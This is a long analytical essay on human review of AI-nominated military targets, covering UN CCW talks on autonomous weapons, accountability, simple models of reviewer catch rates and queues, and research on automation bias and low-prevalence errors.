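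A reviewer who sees only a score can do little except pick a cut-off. Suppose well-calibrated software makes 200 nominations, scoring half at 95 per cent and half at 75 per cent. Five of the high-scoring nominations and 25 of the low-scoring ones are wrong. A reviewer who refuses every low-scoring nomination has a catch rate of 25 in 30, or 83 per cent, and a false refusal rate of 75 in 170, or 44 per cent. This is a working filter by the definition used earlier, but the software could apply the same cut-off itself, so the reviewer adds nothing to the filtering.

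The reviewer also contributes nothing to tracking. If a family moved into the building this morning, a decent commander would want to know, but neither the score nor the reviewer's answer would change. An analyst watching a drone feed would have to notice the family. Tracing might still succeed through someone else, such as an officer who chose the software, knows how it fails and set the thirty-second limit. But it fails if that officer assumes the reviewer's signature is enough.

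Ekelhof's account makes a thirty-second approval easiest to defend. If analysts spent three days validating the building and a lawyer checked the estimate of civilian harm, the approval is a last look at work that people have already done properly. If software did most of that work in minutes, there was little human control at the earlier stages either. An inspector who saw only the approval step could not tell the two cases apart. Ekelhof describes military practice well, but her account gives a careless organisation some excuse, because everyone in a long process can assume that somebody else checked.

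The rules for autonomous weapons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) do not directly apply, since a person decides to attack. The attack would still meet some of them, because one bomb on one building is limited in time and place. But the ICRC also holds that software may inform an attacker's legal judgments and must not replace them. A reviewer who has only a score has nothing else to base those judgments on, so the arrangement fails this requirement too. This review could count as meaningful human control only under Ekelhof's account, and only if other people had already made those judgments.

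### "Control" or "judgment"

In April 2016, the US delegation in Geneva explained why it preferred the directive's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment". It argued that an operator who controlled every aspect of a weapon could still press the button by reflex whenever the weapon recommended a strike, and so exercise hardly any judgment. Moyes objected to the same kind of operator but drew the opposite conclusion about the wording. The delegation also argued that automation can help carry out a human decision, for instance when a homing missile hits the chosen vehicle more reliably than an unguided one.

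The two terms also differ in practice, because people can exercise judgment before launch and then leave the weapon alone, whereas "control" suggests that somebody keeps directing it. As the experts finished their report in September 2026, the delegate of Turkey, which makes armed drones, put on record that references to control and human judgment should not require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey also held that these references created no new legal standard.

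Campaigners and the Red Cross want the word "control" because even a good decision can go out of date, and someone must then be able to stop the weapon. Austria told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But a state can support the word without supporting strict rules. Russia told the same meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose its own methods.

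Both sides are partly right about what an approval step requires. The reviewer needs judgment to reject wrong nominations and control to stop a series of attacks that has begun to go wrong.

The United States also promoted its approach outside the CCW. In February 2023 the State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It is not legally binding and does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits, can make "context-informed judgments" and are less prone to automation bias. The February version also called for human control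 over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version omitted this.

REAIM, a separate series of summits on military AI, has lost support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed its 2024 document in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 participants signed the next document, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

### The United Nations text

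In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft known as the rolling text. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version would have prohibited systems without context-appropriate human control and judgment. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has no such prohibition, but states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects are lawful.

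The December draft listed ways to achieve this. A person should assess the legal obligations, with particular attention to the effects of letting a weapon identify, select and engage targets. States should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Weapons should not be able to significantly change their own mission parameters, and they should have either a way to be deactivated in time or a self-disabling mechanism.

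The list did not include approval of each target. According to Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, the chair had asked at an online consultation in May 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. The December measures would allow such control, because a commander can set most of them before launch.

The December draft had one line on automation bias, which said states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control in its March 2026 statement, *Box IV* (2026). The draft's line at least put the problem before governments, but it specified no measures, so a state could claim to have complied after giving operators a one-hour lecture. The draft had no line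 on algorithm aversion, although an operator who dismisses a correct warning that a building is a hospital can also kill civilians.

European civilian law is slightly more specific. The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires providers of high-risk AI to enable human overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough. They argue that over-reliance also comes from the system's design and the context in which people use it, and that a law focused on providers does not adequately address these causes.

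The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after heavy editing on the last day. US and Russian diplomats forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation. That requirement was the closest the talks had come to making an approval step mandatory.

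*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarizes the Post's findings more fully. The diplomats also removed clauses requiring the weapons to work predictably and reliably and their users to consider ethics. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to the closed-door meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The ICRC (2026) and Human Rights Watch (2026) had both defended the predictability requirement.

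The Post noted that the Pentagon's directive contains provisions similar to some of the deleted ones. This is less contradictory than it looks, because a government can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, as Washington was then preparing to do, but needs other states' agreement to change a treaty.

The central phrase also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Read literally, the new wording requires only the judgment to be human, so software could supply the control. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because, in its view, the text made clear that people exercise the control.

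Decision-support software is mostly outside the report's scope. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that can only make recommendations to a reviewer does not meet that definition by itself. But the definition depends on what a system can do, and the chair told delegates that the system's intended purpose was irrelevant. The Altius drone would probably count as autonomous in Geneva because it can complete an attack alone, even if the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous.

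The definition might extend even further. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari considers a network in which a sensor finds a target, an analytical engine processes the data and a weapon elsewhere attacks. Read literally, the definition could include the sensor and the engine simply because they are capable of contributing. It is unclear whether states intended this. Klare (2026) reports that states discussed AI in targeting and decision-making more broadly at a separate UN meeting in June 2026, which the United States did not attend.

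### The review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

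The last night of bargaining was largely about wording. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Both expressions were gone by half past three, reportedly because Russia objected, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter account sharply critical of the result. The experts now have a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and only after that will states decide whether it should be binding.

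The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. The United States and Russia can each still veto a protocol in 2028. Løvold concludes that states wanting rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

### Blame without control

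Even a treaty that required a person to approve every attack might do harm if the person's role were nominal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes one way this can happen in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure.

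One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had misled them. Another is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving and relied on a safety driver to step in, but she was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but later charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, which was to spend hours monitoring a car that rarely needed intervention.

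The reviewer who has thirty seconds to decide is in a similar position. If the supposed command post turns out to be a clinic, the records will show who approved the strike, but may not show who chose the software, set the time limit or decided that a score was enough information.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that create such roles. Most applied to civilian decisions in areas such as welfare and criminal justice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. Similarly, military commanders who would hesitate to let software with a 13 per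 cent error rate choose targets might accept it if a person has to sign off on its choices.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan. An army cannot publish the details of its targeting software, but it could show the evidence to legislators or an inspector with security clearance. Green's argument also depends on how badly people perform as overseers, which can vary between tasks. A policy that fails in a welfare office might work for a crew with a clear picture of the target.

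A good reply to both critics is that an accountable person is worth having even if that person rarely catches an error. The laws of war impose duties on people, and a victim's family cannot put software on trial. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, worries about what happens when nobody is in control. Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone maker on a swarm that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If such a swarm killed farmers by mistake, investigators could examine only the decision to launch it. Requiring approval for each attack would at least leave a record of who approved it and what they knew.

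An older case without AI suggests what such a record can achieve. In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, said the crew sent the coordinates to its headquarters about a minute before firing. Staff there had access to a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but they did not notice the match. Headquarters did not stop the attack, but investigators could reconstruct the failure, and the military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties were administrative because investigators found that the attack was unintentional, and the charity considered them inadequate.

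In that case, people beyond the gunship's crew were punished, which Elish fears will not happen when a machine is involved. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) draws a stricter conclusion. It argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control, so a reviewer who lacks control cannot provide it. This goes too far if it means that nobody can be accountable. The officer who set the thirty-second limit can be held responsible, as the tracing condition allows, and can change the limit after the first mistake.

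Blame also affects how reviewers behave. Reviewers who expect punishment only for wrong strikes have a reason to refuse more nominations, including correct ones. If commanders reprimand them only when a missile launcher escapes, they have a reason to approve more. An army that wants reviewers to use their judgment therefore has to investigate both kinds of error, and to treat careless decisions differently from reasonable ones that turned out badly.

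## How many machine errors can a reviewer catch as time shrinks and volume grows?

Fear of blame can make a reviewer refuse more nominations or fewer. Either way, the accuracy of the remaining attacks depends on which nominations the reviewer refuses. A small model illustrates this, using numbers that do not describe any real army or software.

### What a refusal is worth

Let e be the share of nominations that are wrong, d the catch rate and f the false refusal rate. A wrong target gets through when the nomination is wrong and the reviewer fails to refuse it, which happens in e(1 − d) of all cases. A correct target gets through in (1 − e)(1 − f) of them. The share of approved targets that are wrong is therefore:

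e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations and 100 of them are wrong (e = 0.10). The reviewer catches half of the wrong ones (d = 0.5) and refuses one in twenty of the correct ones (f = 0.05). That leaves 905 approved targets, of which 50 are wrong, so the review has cut the error rate from 10 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

The reviewer also refused 45 correct nominations, so almost half of the 95 refusals were mistakes. Correct nominations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a low false refusal rate produces many false refusals. A commander who looked only at the refused nominations might conclude that the reviewer was guessing, although the review was useful.

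Now suppose the reviewer refuses 30 per cent of the wrong nominations and 30 per cent of the correct ones. The approved list contains 70 wrong targets and 630 correct ones, so the error rate is still 10 per cent. Whenever d equals f, the error rate stays at e. A headquarters' record of refusals is therefore not evidence of careful review unless it also knows how many of the refused targets were wrong. Wrong attacks fall from 100 to 70, but deleting 300 nominations at random would, on average, achieve the same reduction. With a catch rate of 20 per cent and a false refusal rate of 30 per cent, review would raise the error rate to about 11 per cent.

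When most nominations are correct, the error rate among approved targets depends mainly on the catch rate. If the reviewer in the original example caught 90 per cent of the wrong nominations, the error rate would drop from 5.5 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Eliminating false refusals instead would lower it only to 5.3 per cent. The harm from false refusals is that some launchers survive to fire.

### Ten nominations a day, then a hundred

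People near the targets are affected by the number of wrong attacks, whatever the percentage. That number is the volume of nominations multiplied by e(1 − d). Naito (2026) uses the same expression in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about patent offices, courts and journals that face a flood of AI-written submissions.

At 10 nominations a day, with e still at 0.10 and a catch rate of 0.8, the reviewer approves 0.2 wrong targets a day, or one every five days. At 100 a day, a hurried reviewer who catches only 0.3 of the errors approves seven wrong targets a day. The higher volume alone would have raised the number to two a day, and the lower catch rate adds the other five. To get back to one every five days at the higher volume, the reviewer would have to catch 98 per cent of the errors. The result would be the same if the catch rate returned to 0.8 and the software's error rate fell from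 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

The headquarters might not notice that anything had gone wrong. Naito points out that an institution observes only the errors its reviewers catch. In this example, caught errors rise from 0.8 a day to three, so a commander who tracked them would see reviewers catching almost four times as many as before. The errors they missed would have multiplied by 35, and the first damage reports would reveal few of them.

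### Waiting in line

Four reviewers who split sixty nominations an hour have at most four minutes for each, even with no breaks, handovers or telephone calls. In practice, the limit is lower because nominations do not arrive evenly.

A reviewer in this group of four receives 15 nominations an hour on average. In the standard queueing model for one reviewer, nominations arrive at random and review times vary. The average time from arrival to decision is t/(1 − u), where t is the average review time and u is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

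| Average review time | Share of time busy | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25% | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 3 minutes 36 seconds | 90% | 36 minutes |
| 3 minutes 48 seconds | 95% | 76 minutes |

A reviewer who takes 3 minutes 36 seconds has only 24 seconds to spare on each nomination, so when nominations arrive in bunches, the backlog clears very slowly. If each review takes four minutes, the backlog grows without limit. If the four reviewers shared one queue, the waits would be shorter, but the four-minute limit would stay the same.

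A commander who wants to hit a mobile launcher cannot wait 36 minutes for a decision. More reviewers would help, but they need training and security clearances. The staff could set the software to nominate fewer targets, but that gives up some of the speed the army bought it for. Or the reviewers could spend two minutes on each nomination instead of 3 minutes 36 seconds, which would cut the average time to a decision from 36 minutes to four. This option needs no budget or order. It lowers the catch rate, but the drop is hard to see for the reason Naito gives. Pressure for faster decisions therefore tends to shorten t, the time spent on each review.

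Naito doubts that hiring can solve the problem for long. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year and nothing else changes, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. His argument assumes that outsiders decide how much work arrives, as they do at a patent office. But an army controls its own software and could limit nominations to what its reviewers can handle. It could, for example, set a minimum time for each review. A five-minute minimum would limit four reviewers to 48 nominations an hour.

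Most proposals for a minimum concern much shorter times. In April 2026 ARI, an American advocacy group, suggested that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defences. It cites research in which people needed about three seconds to gain a minimal grasp of a situation and learned little more after about seven. Some of this research measured how quickly drivers take in a traffic scene, which is easier than working out whether a building still houses a command post.

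ARI describes five seconds as a precondition for oversight and does not promise that it would be enough. It argues in its report that when the window is ten seconds or less, the difference between manual and automatic operation becomes meaningless. At a headquarters, a five-second rule would hardly matter, since four reviewers could follow it and still approve 2,880 targets an hour.

### What hurry does to judgment

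Shorter reviews do harm only if they lower the catch rate, and there is evidence from patent examination that they do. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Like target reviewers, examiners accept or refuse what somebody else puts forward. But examiners have hours for each case, so this research is only weak evidence of what happens when minutes shrink to seconds.

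In a laboratory experiment, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*) asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Those given ten seconds per bag were right 90.4 per cent of the time, and those given five seconds were right 83.7 per cent of the time. Most of the additional errors were missed weapons. The five-second group also searched less of a harmless bag before clearing it.

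In one experiment, participants searched images for weapons, and each could learn that the weapons usually appeared in one quarter of the image. With ten seconds to search, they found weapons equally well wherever they appeared, but with five seconds they did worse when the weapon was outside that quarter. If target reviewers behave the same way, hurried reviewers may still catch familiar mistakes, such as a bus labelled as a tank, but miss unfamiliar ones.

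The researchers told participants that a bag would count as clear if they ran out of time. This probably exaggerated the effect, since some of the missed weapons may have been in bags that participants hadn't finished judging. A person on the loop is in a similar position, because the attack goes ahead unless they object.

Even so, the share of weapons found dropped by about nine percentage points, far less than the catch rate's fall from 0.8 to 0.3 in the worked example. If the catch rate fell only to 0.7, a reviewer facing 100 nominations a day would approve three wrong targets instead of seven. Most of the increase to three would come from the higher volume.

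It is less clear whether time pressure also makes people rely more on the machine. In the luggage experiment, an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time gave advice on half of the bags. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that participants who had five seconds relied on it more. Participants had little reason to do so, however, because they were slightly more accurate without it.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people relied more on an automated system when they had less time. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered once, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system that they knew was 92.3 per cent accurate, and then answered again. They changed their answers on 17.7 per cent of pairs after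 a two-second look and on 14.8 per cent after ten seconds. The greater reliance was partly sensible, because their first answers were less accurate after a shorter look.

When the system was wrong, many participants gave up a correct answer to agree with it. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 44 per cent after a two-second look, 45 per cent after five seconds and 31 per cent after ten. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each limit, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of time.

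The participants also rejected correct advice. Human review lowered accuracy in this task, from 92.3 per cent for the system alone to 78.9 per cent for participants using it. Even if they accepted all of the system's mistakes, they must have rejected about 15 per cent of its correct answers to score that low.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists and other pathology staff to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. For half of the images, they had a ten-second countdown. They abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7 per cent each. The countdown seemed to make these errors larger, with estimates off by an average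 of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. But with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

Together, the experiments are better evidence that hurry makes people less accurate than that it makes them more gullible. They also set a time limit for each image, whereas Rosbach and colleagues note that in their own field the pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting. A reviewer with 40 nominations in the queue can skip the second source altogether, which the participants in these experiments could not do.

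### Long watches and rare errors

Some reviewers face the opposite difficulty because almost nothing goes wrong. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals late in a shift. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second, and their performance changed little after that.

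*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the classic experiments on vigilance used passing signals, while a screener examines an image that stays on the screen until the screener moves on. The task in those experiments is therefore more like supervising an automatic defence system, where a sign of trouble may appear briefly and vanish, than like reviewing target nominations.

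Screeners also miss a larger share of items when those items are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for tools among other everyday objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that even trained radiologists and airport screeners are prone to this problem, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

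Wrong nominations are the rare item a target reviewer has to spot, so the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them as the software improves. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 1, and the reviewer, who now sees few errors, catches half of them instead of 80 per cent. For every 1,000 nominations, the reviewer then approves five wrong ones instead of 20, but would have approved only two at the old catch rate. The update is still worth having, but it helps less than the drop in the software's error rate suggests.

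Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare items. They found that people demanded far more evidence before reporting an item when it was rare, but found no reliable change in their ability to tell it from its surroundings. People who demand more evidence usually raise fewer false alarms as well. A reviewer who seldom sees a wrong nomination would thus be likely to miss more wrong ones but also refuse fewer correct ones, and might seem to be improving.

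Professional experience and time limits did not significantly change the shift. Immediate feedback after each decision made it larger, probably because the feedback kept reminding people how rare the item was. Laboratory studies that give such feedback may therefore overstate the problem for target reviewers, who seldom learn right away whether they were correct. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

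Without feedback, people sometimes assign too many items to a rare category rather than too few. In experiments where people sorted items one at a time and one category became rare, they began to put borderline items in it that they would previously have left out. A reviewer of very accurate software could similarly begin to treat slightly odd but correct nominations as wrong. So far, this effect has not appeared reliably in visual search, where withholding feedback has at most removed the tendency to miss rare items.

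### Adding a second reviewer

Requiring two approvals is an obvious response to a low catch rate. If 10 per cent of nominations are wrong (e = 0.10) and each reviewer independently catches 80 per cent of those errors, one reviewer would wrongly approve 2 per cent of all nominations. With two reviewers, that would fall to 0.4 per cent.

The improvement is much smaller when both reviewers depend on the same information, which is the common-cause failure described earlier. Suppose that in half of cases reviewers see only the machine's own evidence and so cannot recognise an error, and that each reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors in the other half. With one reviewer, the share of nominations that are wrong and approved is 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 6 per cent. With two, it is 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04), or 5.2 per cent. Adding more reviewers could not bring it below 5 per cent, because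 they would all miss the errors that the shared evidence conceals, such as the clinic that the database lists as a barracks.

An inspector could easily miss this. Testing the single reviewer would give an overall catch rate of 40 per cent. If the inspector then assumed that a second reviewer would independently catch 40 per cent of the remaining errors, they would predict a 3.6 per cent share of wrong approvals, well below the true 5.2 per cent.

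A second approval also takes time. If four reviewers must each examine twice as many nominations, they have at most two minutes for each one instead of four. If each reviewer independently refuses 5 per cent of correct nominations, the pair will refuse nearly 10 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together for rare items, but this did not improve detection. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help either, so extra minutes will not necessarily raise the catch rate.

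The army would do better to give the existing reviewer a separate source of evidence more often. If this cut c from 0.5 to 0.25, one reviewer would wrongly approve 4 per cent of nominations, fewer than two reviewers do when c is 0.5. But comparing the second source with the nomination takes time, and reviewers can skip the comparison when the queue grows, which raises c. At 0.8, one reviewer wrongly approves 8.4 per cent of nominations and two wrongly approve 8.1 per cent. Review then removes less than a fifth of the software's errors, regardless of the number of reviewers.

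### Options that never reach the screen

The calculations so far leave out any target or alternative that the software did not nominate. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* that speed does most to displace judgment in this selection of options. He uses "triage trap" to describe a way of working in which software determines which options reach the commander, who ends up approving the only one shown.

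He distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which a commander can see several plausible targets and chooses the wrong one because the software recommends it. Training people to be more sceptical may help with automation bias, but it does much less for a commander in the triage trap, who has nothing on the screen to compare the recommendation with.

Suppose the evidence leaves three buildings that might be the enemy's command post, with probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 per cent. A commander who saw all three would probably ask for another drone pass. If the software shows only the most likely one, the commander has to approve or reject it, and rejecting it does not bring up the other two. A reviewer who did very well on a test of catching machine errors could still be misled by this omission, because the test would measure only responses to what appeared on the screen.

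Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was searching hotel camera footage for a particular person, who left by a side exit, head lowered and in a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera's footage below better matches from elsewhere. Later another sensor suggested that the person had left the building, so an analyst rewound the video and recognised the person's uneven walk. The software had not malfunctioned, and nobody would have looked again without the other sensor. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates why an opponent would want to learn what a system tends to rank low.

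Human staff also filter what commanders see. No commander has ever watched all the raw video, and staff officers can present one favoured option and play down the rest. Showing more options also takes up review time, since a reviewer with four minutes has only 80 seconds for each of three candidate buildings. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify which decisions require the software to show rival explanations, other possible targets or the uncertainty in its output, and he accepts that this would slow decisions somewhat. He would relax such rules for missile defence, where there may be only seconds to act, and keep them for planned strikes.

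### Slowness as restraint

Even if a reviewer caught every error, an army could destroy far more by using software that finds far more lawful targets than people could. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. The system would match the analysts' annual total in two days.

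Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, developed this argument with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The laws of war prohibit some attacks and permit others but generally do not oblige anyone to attack. In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, Shany and Shereshevsky call the most harm the law allows a "ceiling" and the harm that armies actually do a "floor". Some of the gap exists because soldiers and governments hold back, out of compassion or to make peace easier later. Shereshevsky adds that armies have also done less harm than the law allows because they could not find and attack every permitted target. Faster software removes much of that limit, so harm can rise towards the ceiling without anyone breaking the law.

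Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical. Nobody knows whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy less without such software, or would attack as many targets as its analysts could find. The supply of aircraft, munitions and crews also limits the number of attacks, however fast the software produces targets. He also accepts that AI may help armies tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, which would reduce a different kind of harm.

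Human review could preserve some of the old restraint, because a reviewer can refuse a lawful target. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, consider this an important difference between decision-support systems and weapons that attack everything they are permitted to. In their view, the person keeps a real choice even under heavy pressure to follow the recommendation. Their argument is about human dignity, for which the ability to refuse is enough. But restraint reduces the destruction only if reviewers use that ability, and a reviewer with one minute may spend all of it checking that the software has identified the target correctly.

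Restraint of this kind also counts against a reviewer in the model above. Sparing a lawful target that the software identified correctly raises the false refusal rate, so an army that judged its reviewers only by d and f would penalise them for showing mercy.

Shereshevsky suggests changing the law to make up for the lost restraint. When software has helped to choose the target, lawyers could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or the law could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would probably shorten the reviewers' queue, because fewer nominations would qualify. He warns that such rules could also encourage the defending side to place more fighters and equipment among civilians.

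## When do people in other fields defer to automated advice?

Reviewers can miss a machine's mistakes even when they have plenty of time and a reliable way to check. Psychologists began measuring this in aviation in the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over work that pilots had done with dials and paper checklists. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine.

### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

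In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias, in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. As Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA, the students used a joystick to stay on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. They had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone.

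Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Its prompts were correct for 88 of the 100 events. It gave no prompt for six events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed about 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions, although the evidence against each one was on the same screen. If those instructions had been nominations, the catch rate would have been about 35 per cent.

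The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They gained roughly 11 correct responses where the aid worked and lost six where it failed. If they had kept relying on it to the same degree, the aid would have had to fail on more than about one event in five to do more harm than good.

The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar gap between opinion and behaviour among pilots. During a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that this message alone was not enough to diagnose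 a fire. Asking reviewers whether they trust the software would therefore tell an army little about how often they follow its mistakes.

### Where the attention goes

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained such errors by how people divide their attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to the one a machine handles well and more to the others. This usually causes no harm because the machine is right, which gives them another reason to check less. When the machine fails, they may be paying attention to another task.

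People may also look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, cite experiments in which some people examined all the information they needed to spot a mistake in the advice but followed it anyway. So a log showing that a reviewer opened the drone footage is weak evidence that the reviewer compared it with the nomination.

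Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice did not remove them. Their account suggests that this is because expertise helps people judge evidence only if they look at it, and long experience with a reliable aid gives experts less reason to do so.

Checking a reliable aid less often is partly reasonable. If an aid is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes five minutes, a person who checks everything will spend more than eight hours for every error found. That would be absurd for catching a spelling mistake, but it might be justified to avoid an attack on a clinic. Whether a person relies on the aid too much depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on how often the aid is right.

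*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found the bias among people with a single task as well as those with competing tasks. Those with a single task were typically diagnosing something rather than monitoring a system, and the advice was hard to verify. A target reviewer who has to work out what a building is used for is in much the same position. However, Lyell and Coiera caution that few of the studies reported whether the errors were significantly more common with the aid than without it.

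### Better software, weaker checks

People seem to check an automated system less when its performance is steady. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people perform several flight tasks while an automatic system monitored for engine faults. Participants whose system had constant reliability noticed about a third of its failures, while those whose system switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes noticed about four-fifths. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* also links automation bias to consistently high accuracy. Lyell and Magrabi's team warns that more accurate prescribing software could leave clinicians less able to detect its failures.

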